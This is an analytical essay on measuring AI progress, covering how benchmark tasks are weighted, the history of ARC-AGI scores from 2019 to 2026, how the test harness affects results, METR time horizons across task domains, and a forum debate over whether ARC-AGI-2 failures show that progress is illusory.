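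People's habits also change, so researchers have to choose which year's basket to use. In an invented example, a model's score on everyday questions rises from 90% to 95% while its score on long programming jobs rises from 20% to 70%. If people spend 90% of their AI budget on everyday questions and 10% on programming at the start, the index rises by 9.5 points using those weights. If they split their budget evenly by the end, the later weights give a rise of 27.5 points. Economists face the same difficulty when they compare living standards over time. Cowen suggests that researchers could also estimate how people will use AI in five years and track progress on those uses, but the index would then depend on a forecast.

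Others would weight tasks by where they expect AI to be most valuable. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, argue that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few sectors that can profit from the strongest models, and that it would be a mistake to base a test on each industry's share of the economy. Their benchmark covers fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12%. For an investor in AI companies, this weighting may be a better guide than one based on everyday use. But a model that scores 12% on these tasks could still score above 90% on the questions that most people ask.

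## Following a human-easy test over time: the ARC puzzles, 2019 to 2026

The ARC puzzles have gone through three versions in seven years, so they show how scores on a human-easy test change over time. Language models scored close to zero on each version at first and did well later. The improvement took about five years on the first version and about five months on the third.

### Measuring how well a system learns

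The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the puzzles in 2019 with the paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not how skilled it already is. A program that beats every person at Go may have played more games than anyone could in a lifetime and may be useless at any other game, so its skill at Go reveals little about how well it would learn something new. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how the puzzles were meant to prevent a system from scoring well through extensive practice. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help, and each comes with only a handful of examples, too few for the usual kind of training.

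An invented puzzle shows what solving an ARC task involves. Each grid is black with several grey shapes on it. In the first example, the shapes have three, four and seven cells, and the output is the same grid with the seven-cell shape in red. That shape has the most cells, but it is also the tallest and the nearest to the top, so any of these could be the reason. In the second example, the shape that turns red is at the bottom, which rules out position. In the third, a column of five cells stays grey while a block two cells high and three wide turns red, which rules out height. The remaining explanation is that the shape with the most cells turns red. The test grid has five shapes, the largest with nine cells, so the solver has to redraw the whole grid with those nine cells in red.

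A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong, but solvers get two guesses. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes ARC Prize's explanation that some puzzles are deliberately ambiguous and need a second guess.

### Four slow years and a sudden jump

People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version, ARC-AGI-1. The first contest, in 2020, had 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the puzzles. The winning program tried a huge number of combinations of hand-written operations, such as rotating or recolouring a shape, until one combination fitted the examples.

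Language models did worse. Their scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). In December 2024, the o3 preview scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's $10,000 spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. At the rate of progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, models would have reached 75% in about 2080.

o3 scored higher mainly because it worked through a long chain of reasoning before answering, while GPT-3 and GPT-4o answered more or less directly. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, even the newest models of March 2026 did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they answered without such reasoning. Before o3, four years of larger models and more training data had barely raised the score, so no one could have predicted the jump from the earlier scores.

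ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) announced the next version along with the result. ARC-AGI-2, which opened in March 2025, kept the coloured grids but used rules with several steps. An ARC-AGI-2 version of the invented puzzle might have a small key in one corner that pairs numbers of holes with colours. The solver would have to find the largest shape, count its holes, look up the colour and slide the recoloured shape to the edge of the grid. *ARC-AGI-3* puts the average human time for ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at about 300 seconds, longer than the minute or two that Kamradt gave.

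In April 2025 the public version of o3 scored 41 to 53% on ARC-AGI-1, depending on its reasoning setting, but no more than 3% on ARC-AGI-2. The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* called this clear evidence that AI was far below human-level general intelligence.

Scores then rose quickly. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 52.9% at $1.90 per puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* describes this score as above the human baseline, although most published human averages are higher. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that the start-up Poetiq got the same model to 75% on the public puzzles by changing the prompt and the code around the model.

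The annual contest is harder in one respect, because entries must run offline on limited hardware. The winner in November 2025 scored 24.03%, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the cost as $0.20 per puzzle. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% in the results of December 4, 2026. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that Chen's score was on hidden puzzles. Faisal reports that three other teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize.

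*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. It used an open model, compressed to fit on four modest graphics processors. Several copies of the model independently wrote programs to turn each input grid into its output and tested them on the examples. Another step inspected the results and corrected the answers. Frieder attributes the score to the combination of many such choices. The 2020 winner also searched for a program that fitted the examples, but people had written the building blocks by hand.

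Some of the improvement may come from practice. ARC Prize believes that leading models have trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, perhaps generated for the purpose. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched the number 3 with green and 6 with magenta. ARC puzzles use those codes, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC data, though it doesn't show how much that helped. With enough practice, a test of learning becomes partly a test of acquired skill, which Chollet had wanted to avoid.

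### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which opened on March 25, 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the aim, and has to work out by trial what the keys do, guess what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. To make practice less useful, ARC Prize published only 25 of the games and made the private ones different from those.

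The score depends on how many actions the player needs. In a trial contest in 2025, the two best entries had explored as many actions as possible in the hope of stumbling on a solution, and the winner scored 12.58%. Counting actions penalizes this. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the first-time human players who completed it by their number of actions and takes the median player as the baseline. If that player needed h actions and the AI needed a, then

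level score = (h / a)²

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs three times as many gets 11%. The maximum for a level is 115%. Only moves in the game count, so time spent thinking between moves does not lower the score.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* weights each level by its number, so the fifth counts five times as much as the first. In an invented game with five levels, an agent might do this:

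| Level | Baseline actions | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 5 | 40 | not completed | 0% |

The weighted total is 1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1 = 4.75 out of 15, or 32%. The agent finished four of the five levels, so its completion rate was 80%. Even if it had matched the baseline's pace on all four, it would have scored only 67%. The final score is the average over all games.

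The baseline was originally the second-best player's performance. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made luck too important, because one unlucky early choice could rule out the best possible result. Switching to the median and raising the cap on level scores together increased results by only about half a percentage point.

momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, a forum comment, objects that the scoring punishes anything below human level so heavily that it is close to a yes-or-no test. That overstates the problem, since an agent that needs 50% more actions than the baseline still gets 44%. But the formula does make moderate differences look large. An agent that completed every level with 3.6 times the baseline number of actions would score 7.8%, and one that needed 1.26 times as many would score 63%.

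The comment's point about the comparison with people is better supported. ARC Prize announced that people could solve 100% of the games while leading models scored below 1%. The 100% means that at least two people solved each game. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which is still far above the models' scores at launch.

### From 0.5% to 100%

The best model at launch was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.5%. The later models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous" for a model so good at mathematics and code. Less than two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

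| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra, using OpenAI's preferred harness, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also noticed that the model described each game's rules in its own compact notation, which it used to keep track of the game and plan its moves.

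Smaller systems also improved. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and Frieder's entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using one graphics processor for nine hours. Frieder's system kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts.

### How the harness changes the score

OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, since the same model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI looked at the model's attempts and found two problems with ARC Prize's harness.

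First, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn from its past moves and some brief notes. Second, the harness dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold at most 42 screens. Some levels take people about 50 actions, and a model that needed that many would no longer have been able to see the start of the level.

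OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and the system summarized the history when it got too long, instead of cutting it off. OpenAI calls this summarizing compaction. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. The widely quoted tripling refers to these two scores. The official score of 7.8% came from private games, and it isn't clear how the changes would have affected it. ARC Prize's technical report describes the public games as easier than the private ones, but its testing policy describes them as harder than the private games it uses to test leading models.

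Other groups got even larger gains on the public games. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with an agent system it had first used to speed up code for graphics processors. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. Their 99% is somewhat inflated because they used another model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

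ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra show the effect on private games. Its standard harness carries forward notes the model saves. Its Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. With the standard harness, the score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, the score was between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium up. One explanation is that, with the standard harness, much of the extra reasoning went into reconstructing what the model had already worked out. The adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

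OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher figure, as EconoTimes notes. Which one measures the model is a matter of dispute.

ARC Prize argues for a plain harness because people can build much of their own intelligence into a more elaborate one. In its early tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, but on another game it scored 0% either way. The harness supplied a strategy that suited only some games. ARC Prize argues that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need such help, and the people in its testing centre had no briefing or tools either. A plain harness also gives every company's model the same conditions.

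OpenAI replies that a benchmark should use a model the way customers do. Its models have access to their earlier reasoning both in training and in products such as ChatGPT, so a harness that deletes it tests them under conditions in which they rarely operate. The two settings also contain no information about the games, so the objection to the Duke harness doesn't apply to them. That objection applies more to a system like that of Zeng and colleagues, which prescribes a way to work out a game's rules.

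OpenAI has the better argument on Chollet's original question, whether a system can learn something new efficiently. People in the testing centre remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and a test that erases part of what a model has learned mostly measures how well the model copes with the loss. That is a real ability, and Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2% suggests that some models are much better at it than others, but the games were meant to test learning. The standard harness is still more useful for comparing companies' models, because the adapters differ between providers. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and says in its testing policy that they "answer different evaluation questions".

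The dispute matters less for the trend, because the best score on the standard harness alone rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in a little over eight months.

### A second test: SimpleBench

Models have also closed the gap with people on SimpleBench, which uses plain-text questions and has no grids, games or complicated harness. Each model's score is an average of five runs. SimpleBench was introduced as a test on which people without specialist knowledge beat the best models, which was true for a time.

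The highest model score in SimpleBench's introduction is Claude Fable's 81.9%, just below the human average of 83.7%. Its makers have since withdrawn the claim that people were ahead and crossed out the words "Still Surpasses" in the site's subtitle, which suggests that a model has now matched or passed that average. The human sample is too small to show exactly when this happened, but the large gap that motivated the test has gone.

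### New versions and new failures

A sceptic can point out that each time models solved one version of ARC, they failed the next.

| Version | Early model score | Later score | Time from release to later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 87.5% (o3 preview, December 2024) | about 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | up to 3% (o3, April 2025) | 91.25% (Chen, December 2026) | about 20 months |
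| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra with adapter, September 2026) | about 5 months |

o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 but about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format and which people also find manageable. If solving ARC-AGI-1 had required the general ability to learn that Chollet had in mind, o3 should have done reasonably well on ARC-AGI-2 too. The pattern may continue with ARC-AGI-4. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release it in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

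However, because ARC Prize looks for tasks that people can do and current models can't, models will score low on each new version at first for as long as such tasks exist. Their repeated failures show that ARC Prize could still find such tasks in 2025 and 2026, but not that the tasks are as common or as easy to find as before.

The shrinking times in the last column also call for some caution, because the scores come from different set-ups and developers have paid more attention to ARC since o3's success. Five months for one version doesn't mean that the next will take as little time. A score near zero on ARC-AGI-1 came before four years in which language models gained only five points, while one on ARC-AGI-3 came before a rise to human-level efficiency within half a year, so neither score indicated how fast models would improve. Anyone who took o3's 3% in April 2025 as a sign of slow progress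 was wrong within a year.

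## Putting human-easy and human-hard tests side by side

o3's 3% on ARC-AGI-2 is a fact about level, which is how good a model is at a task family at a given time. METR's doubling time of seven months is a fact about rate, which is how fast models are getting better. People who reach opposite conclusions about AI progress are often comparing a level in one family with a rate in another. In spring 2025 a sceptic could point to o3's level on the puzzles and an enthusiast to the growth of software horizons, and neither fact counted against the other.

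### Making the two tests comparable

The same models should take both tests. There should be at least two models, released some time apart, because one model's results can't show a rate of progress. Each test should use the same harness for every model. If the older model plays a game with a plain harness and the newer one with an elaborate one, the harness may account for part of the gain. The two tests should also use the same success threshold. Comparing a 50% time horizon on software tasks with a score that requires 16 right answers in a row on simple questions would make the same model look capable on the first test and hopeless on the second. Both tests also need a human baseline, preferably from similar people working under similar conditions.

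In an invented example, a newer model comes out a year after an older one. METR's formula gives the horizons, with a slope (β) of 0.6 for both families.

| | Puzzles that take people 4 min | Software tasks that take people 1 h |
|---|---|---|
| Older model's success rate | 10% | 50% |
| Newer model's success rate | 40% | 70% |
| Older model's horizon | 19 s | 1 h |
| Newer model's horizon | 2 min 30 s | 2 h 40 min |
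| Growth in one year | 7.9-fold | 2.7-fold |

The newer model's horizon is 64 times as long on software as on puzzles. But the horizon grew faster on puzzles, with three doublings in a year compared with 1.4 doublings on software. Newspapers could accurately report both that AI still fails most four-minute puzzles and that it is improving at puzzles twice as fast as at programming.

Comparing rates across families requires the extra assumption that a doubling is the same size of improvement in both. If Lewis is right that no measure of AI has equal units, "twice as fast" has no exact meaning here. It is safer to compare rates within one family, or to ask when the horizon in one family will reach the current horizon in another.

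### Nine benchmarks on one scale

METR's comparison of domains in July 2025 is the most systematic attempt to put human-easy and human-hard tests side by side. METR chose nine existing benchmarks that had published scores for many leading models and some way to estimate how long the tasks take people. It then calculated each model's time horizon on each benchmark, with almost no new experiments.

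Many benchmarks publish only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to estimate both the horizon and the slope. In those cases METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce the published score. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take people two minutes, the other half take 16 minutes, and a model scores 50%. A horizon of 5.7 minutes fits, because the model would then pass 71% of the short tasks and 29% of the long ones. METR tried this shortcut on its own software suite, where it knew the result for every task. The shortcut's horizons were always within a factor of two of the original ones and usually within 25%.

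| Task family | Horizon of the best models, early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests and code | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | not directly comparable | about 20 months |

Computer use is the human-easy family here. A typical task in OSWorld, the main benchmark, is to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation, and the median task took the college students who tried it two minutes. The generation of models that could answer graduate-level science questions had horizons of a few minutes at most on work like this, but their computer-use horizons were growing about as fast as the others. Both measurements are needed, because the level alone would have suggested that models couldn't use computers, and the rate alone would have shown no difference between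 using a computer and doing mathematics.

The OSWorld paper examined 550 failed attempts and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them, often after the model had planned the right steps. This suggests that models have more trouble operating the screen than reasoning. But trouble with the screen can't be the whole explanation, because horizons were also about 50 times shorter on WebArena, a test of website use in which models read the page's underlying structure instead of finding buttons in a picture.

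The self-driving figure comes from a different kind of data. METR took the average distance that Tesla's system drives before the driver takes over, converted it into time at assumed speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways, and multiplied by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). If drivers take over at a constant rate, averaging once every 100 minutes, the system has a 50% chance of driving for 69 minutes without help. The distances came from surveys and tracking apps, and people may use the system mostly where they expect it to work. The 20-month doubling time describes only Tesla's system and may not hold for self-driving as a whole, since METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead.

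METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. But it warns that benchmarks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy for developers to train models to do better on them. It also had hardly any domains with short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether domains that start far behind usually catch up.

### From a gap to a date

If two families have the same doubling time, a gap in level can be converted into a delay. For a gap of G and a doubling time of d,

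delay = d × log2 G

A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, computer use would take about 23 months to reach the horizon that software had at the start, which matches METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. A 40-fold gap gives 21 months, and a 100-fold gap gives 27.

Errors in the human times make little difference to this result. Some of METR's times were rough. The study's author timed himself on a sample of mathematics problems and estimated the times for competitive programming problems from his own preparation for job interviews. But if the gap were 100-fold instead of 50-fold, the delay would grow by only one doubling time, or four months.

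The doubling time matters much more. At seven months per doubling, the family that is 50-fold behind would take more than three years to reach the other's current horizon. If the two families double at different rates, the gap also changes. Over 20 months, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows only twofold, so the slower family falls another 16-fold behind.

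The delay could also be shorter than 23 months. If computer use has the same flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's software tasks, models would pass through it much faster than the formula predicts. Nobody appears to have checked whether computer use has one.

### How computer use has done since

In March 2025, horizons in the stronger domains were 50 to 200 minutes, so a 50-fold gap implies a horizon of one to four minutes for computer use. If that horizon then doubled every four months, it would have reached four to 16 minutes by November 2025 and 13 to 54 minutes by June 2026.

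Progress on OSWorld itself is roughly in line with that. Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark some time after July 2025 and reported that the best scores had risen from less than 10% to almost 70%, close to the human score of 72%. If every task took two minutes and the slope were 0.6, a rise from 10% to 70% would mean that the horizon had doubled five times, from about ten seconds to a little over five minutes.

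Epoch AI is cautious about what the rise in OSWorld scores shows. OSWorld's makers rewrote most of the instructions in July 2025 and have since changed another 10% of them, so some of the gain may come from clearer tasks. About 15% of tasks need only typed commands, and models can do much of another 30% by writing a short program. To fill the blank cells of a spreadsheet, for example, a model may write a few lines of Python where a person would click and drag. A model could therefore improve on this human-easy test by getting better at programming, the human-hard skill the test is supposed to contrast with. This weakens the score as evidence that models have learned to read a screen and click, though it hardly matters to a user who only wants the spreadsheet filled.

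Results on OSWorld 2.0, the longer test from June 2026, are less encouraging. The best models complete about 22% of its tasks that take people under 45 minutes. If those tasks typically take people 30 minutes, that success rate implies a horizon of about seven minutes, roughly half the low end of the predicted range. Computer use may have improved more slowly than predicted, or the new tasks may be harder for their length than the old ones. We would need the same models' results on both versions to tell which. Either way, computer use had not caught up by mid-2026, even though a chart of the original OSWorld would have shown models almost level with people.

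### Whether models improve more on hard items than on easy ones

METR's comparison suggests that AI performance can improve at similar rates on easy and hard task families. An influential earlier study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), suggested otherwise. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested successive models from three model families, including OpenAI's GPT series, on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information. They ranked the items within each subject by how hard people expect them to be, using features such as the number of carries in an addition.

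Models did better on items that people find easier. But as developers made the models larger and trained them to follow instructions, accuracy rose more on hard items than on easy ones, and the models still made errors at every level of difficulty. Newer models also refused fewer questions and gave more wrong answers instead. Users therefore had no range of easy questions where they could safely stop checking the answers.

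Part of the difference between easy and hard items comes from measuring gains in percentage points. Easy items leave less room for such gains, even when the model's log-odds improve as much as on hard items.

Later results are mixed. METR found that the slope of success against the time tasks take people was about the same for weak and strong models on its software tasks, competitive programming and a mathematics contest. A constant slope means that as models improve, their odds of success grow by the same factor on short and long tasks, so the gains did not favor hard tasks. On graduate-level science questions, the slope flattened as models approached the maximum score, which is closer to what Zhou and colleagues found.

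The finding that models make errors at every level of difficulty has held up better, since even the best model on Humanity's First Exam was inconsistent on some elementary questions. But such errors are now much rarer. A user of that model still can't assume that every answer to a simple question is right, but would seldom find a mistake by checking.

### Fast growth where a computer can mark the answer

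In its November 2026 update, METR found the widest differences among tasks that are all hard for people, which complicates the contrast between easy and hard. The 3.6-month doubling time and 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported apply to tasks with checkable answers. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimization.

The 27-hour horizon shouldn't be plotted on the same trend line as METR's earlier horizons. At the new rate, horizons would have grown from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 to 68 hours nine months later. The 12-hour estimate may have been too high, since Cotra gives its confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, and the new tasks may also be harder for their length. Calculating a growth rate from horizons measured on different task suites would mix these effects with real progress.

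Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement, such as designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports that they were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Those verdicts show improvement, but no one can calculate a doubling time from them. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

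One explanation for the difference is reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. It works best when a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where such checks are easy. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, which tests models without outside tools, a set-up that recent training has not focused on. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a speed-up of similar size.

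If ease of checking drives the growth, dividing tests into human-easy and human-hard leaves out an important variable. ARC puzzles are easy for people and a computer can check the answers, and models improved at them very quickly. Designing an evaluation is hard for people and the result is hard to check, and progress there has been slower or at least less visible. A fair comparison of human-easy and human-hard tasks should therefore use tasks that are equally easy to check.

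### Benchmark horizons and work inside AI companies

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on work that their own staff gave to AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the best model available on September 1, 2026, Naam puts the benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

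OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This is an average, and success rates differ widely between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

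Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) had announced a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with agents failing more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks, because the announcement describes what agents can sometimes do, not how often they succeed.

Naam acknowledges several objections. One is that the benchmark side of the comparison is an estimate, which Naam derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR's measured horizon of 27 hours in November is for 50% success. Horizons for 80% success have typically been four to six times shorter, which would make this one about 4.5 to 7 hours. If Naam's 26.7 hours is an 80% horizon, as the comparison implies, it is probably several times too long.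 Using the 80% horizon inferred from METR's measurement would cut the largest OpenAI ratio from 133 to somewhere between 20 and 35.

Another objection is that Anthropic, which has released little comparable data, may be far ahead. This could affect comparisons with the best model from any company, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare like with like.

Impossible tasks are a more serious problem for those ratios. Employees sometimes ask for things that can't be done, or explain them too poorly for anyone to succeed. If 10% of tasks at every length are impossible, an agent must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, this shortens the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.2. If 15% are impossible, the factor is 5, and at 19% it is 32, almost as large as Naam's ratio for OpenAI. The share is unlikely to be that high, but the 80% horizon is extremely sensitive to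 it, so a comparison at 50% would be much more robust.

The human baselines may differ too. If OpenAI's estimates assume its own researchers, who know the code, they would be much shorter than METR's for the same task. On METR's private code, contractors took up to 18 times as long as maintainers. A difference that large could account for most of a 33-fold gap.

Naam's practical point still holds. An employer wants to know how much of its work it can hand over to AI, measured in its own staff's time, and a METR horizon overstates that considerably. METR has long given similar warnings about its tasks. Naam's evidence is a good reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as three days of an employee's work.

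The claim about rate is weaker. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. But success on tasks of the same length rose from 23% to 46% in seven months, a gain of 1.05 in log-odds. With a slope of 0.6, this equals 1.7 doublings of the horizon, or one every four months, close to METR's figure of 3.6 months. The two calculations cover different periods and thresholds, and an 80% horizon can stall while success on longer tasks rises. OpenAI also wrote in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks, which would hide some of their improvement. The internal data therefore show a much lower level than the benchmarks do, but don't settle whether the rate is lower.

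### Reading the two trends together

When the same models take both tests over the same period, the two trends can combine in four ways. Each combination has more than one possible explanation, and choosing between them requires different evidence.

| Human-easy score | Human-hard score | Possible explanations | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Broad improvement; separate training for each family; leaked answers in both | New tasks from a third family that developers haven't trained for |
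| Flat | Rising | A gain limited to expert work; an easy test at its floor or ceiling; a harness that holds models back; leaked answers in the hard test | Scores for individual steps, a second harness and unpublished hard tasks |
| Rising | Flat | Better perception or a better harness; practice on similar puzzles; a hard test at its floor or ceiling | Easy tasks in an unfamiliar format, and partial credit on the hard ones |
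| Flat | Flat | A real slowdown; two tests at their floor or ceiling; test makers replacing tasks as soon as models solve them | Old and new models on the same unchanged tasks of intermediate difficulty |

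## Whether one benchmark can show that progress is illusory

Two posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, used ARC-AGI-2 in spring 2025 to argue that AI had improved much less than its exam results suggested. The first was *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* (Yarrow, 2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do any intellectual task people can. Yarrow reported that OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3-mini had all scored 0.0% on the puzzles. Less than a month later the same writer, under the name Yarrow Bouchard, published *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

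Bouchard argues that exam results are weak evidence of general intelligence. Language models are good at written tests, which many popular benchmarks are. IBM's Deep Blue played grandmaster-level chess in 1996 without being generally intelligent, so a high score on one demanding task proves little. A better test would use simple, unfamiliar problems that almost anyone can solve and where stored knowledge doesn't help. If a model fails those, its exam results must come from something other than the general ability that people use in exams. If successive models keep failing them, that ability has hardly improved, no matter how much exam results have. Bouchard concludes that the models of 2025 were better than those of two years earlier, "but only somewhat".

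The argument can hold even if the puzzles have no practical use. If a newly qualified doctor couldn't continue a simple pattern of shapes, people would wonder how the doctor had passed the exams. Bouchard (2025) argues in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* that models lack the efficient learning that Chollet wanted to measure. On this view, a model could pass hundreds more exams without getting any closer to general intelligence.

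Bouchard also said that a high score on ARC-AGI-2 would count against the argument, because it would show some progress toward AGI. If no system achieves one over the next several years, Bouchard would take that as evidence of slow progress or none.

### Objections from the forum

The commenter calebp replied to Yarrow Bouchard that test makers often select benchmarks adversarially, so low scores a few weeks after release mean little. Bouchard answered that the timing shouldn't matter, because a model that generalizes well should solve unfamiliar puzzles whenever they appear. If a model has to train on the puzzles first, Bouchard argued, that proves it doesn't generalize well.

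This deals with the timing but not the selection. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of simple puzzle, and a model can do 950 of them without special training. A test maker who looks for failures will build the test from the other 50, and the model will score zero even though it generalizes to 95% of simple puzzles. The score shows that a gap exists, but not how large it is. calebp accepted the puzzles as weak evidence of poor generalization, but thought anyone who had used the models already knew they were much better in some areas than in others.

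Puzzle scores may also be a poor guide to whether AI can automate work. An insurer wants to know whether a model can process claims, most of which resemble earlier ones. calebp suspected that AI's small economic effect had more to do with the length of tasks models could complete than with their ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles. This objection is stronger for routine jobs than for research, where unfamiliar problems are much of the work. In a January 2026 comment under *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, Bouchard also called economically useful work in real settings probably one of the best measures, because it is very hard to game.

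Ben West, another commenter, questioned whether the scores were flat. By the figures available in April 2025, they had risen from 0.8% for o1 to 4% for o3 in about a year. That is more than two doublings, and exponential growth from a very low level looks flat at first. Bouchard replied that someone who eats one sandwich today and two tomorrow has also doubled their consumption. Both had a point, and West admitted that forecasting from so few results was a bad idea.

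Later scores supported West's reading. Greg Colbourn pointed out in January 2026 that the top score had reached 54%. The 2026 contest winner scored 91.25%. Bouchard had written that a top score below 60% on January 1, 2026 would be no surprise, and the score was indeed below 60%. But a rise from 3% to 54% in eight months is a lot of progress by Bouchard's own standard.

### What a failure can refute

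One clear counterexample refutes the claim that a model can do any intellectual task that people can. o3 solved three or four of 120 puzzles, while people succeeded in most of their attempts. Bouchard was right to call this clear evidence that o3 fell far short of human-level general intelligence.

A newer model can fail the same test as an older one and still have improved by almost any amount on other tasks. Bouchard's list of zeros gives GPT-2, which had a time horizon of two seconds, the same score as GPT-4.5. Anyone who takes the zeros as a sign that little has changed must also believe that little changed between those two models. Another commenter, titotal, distrusted METR's chart because it understated the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

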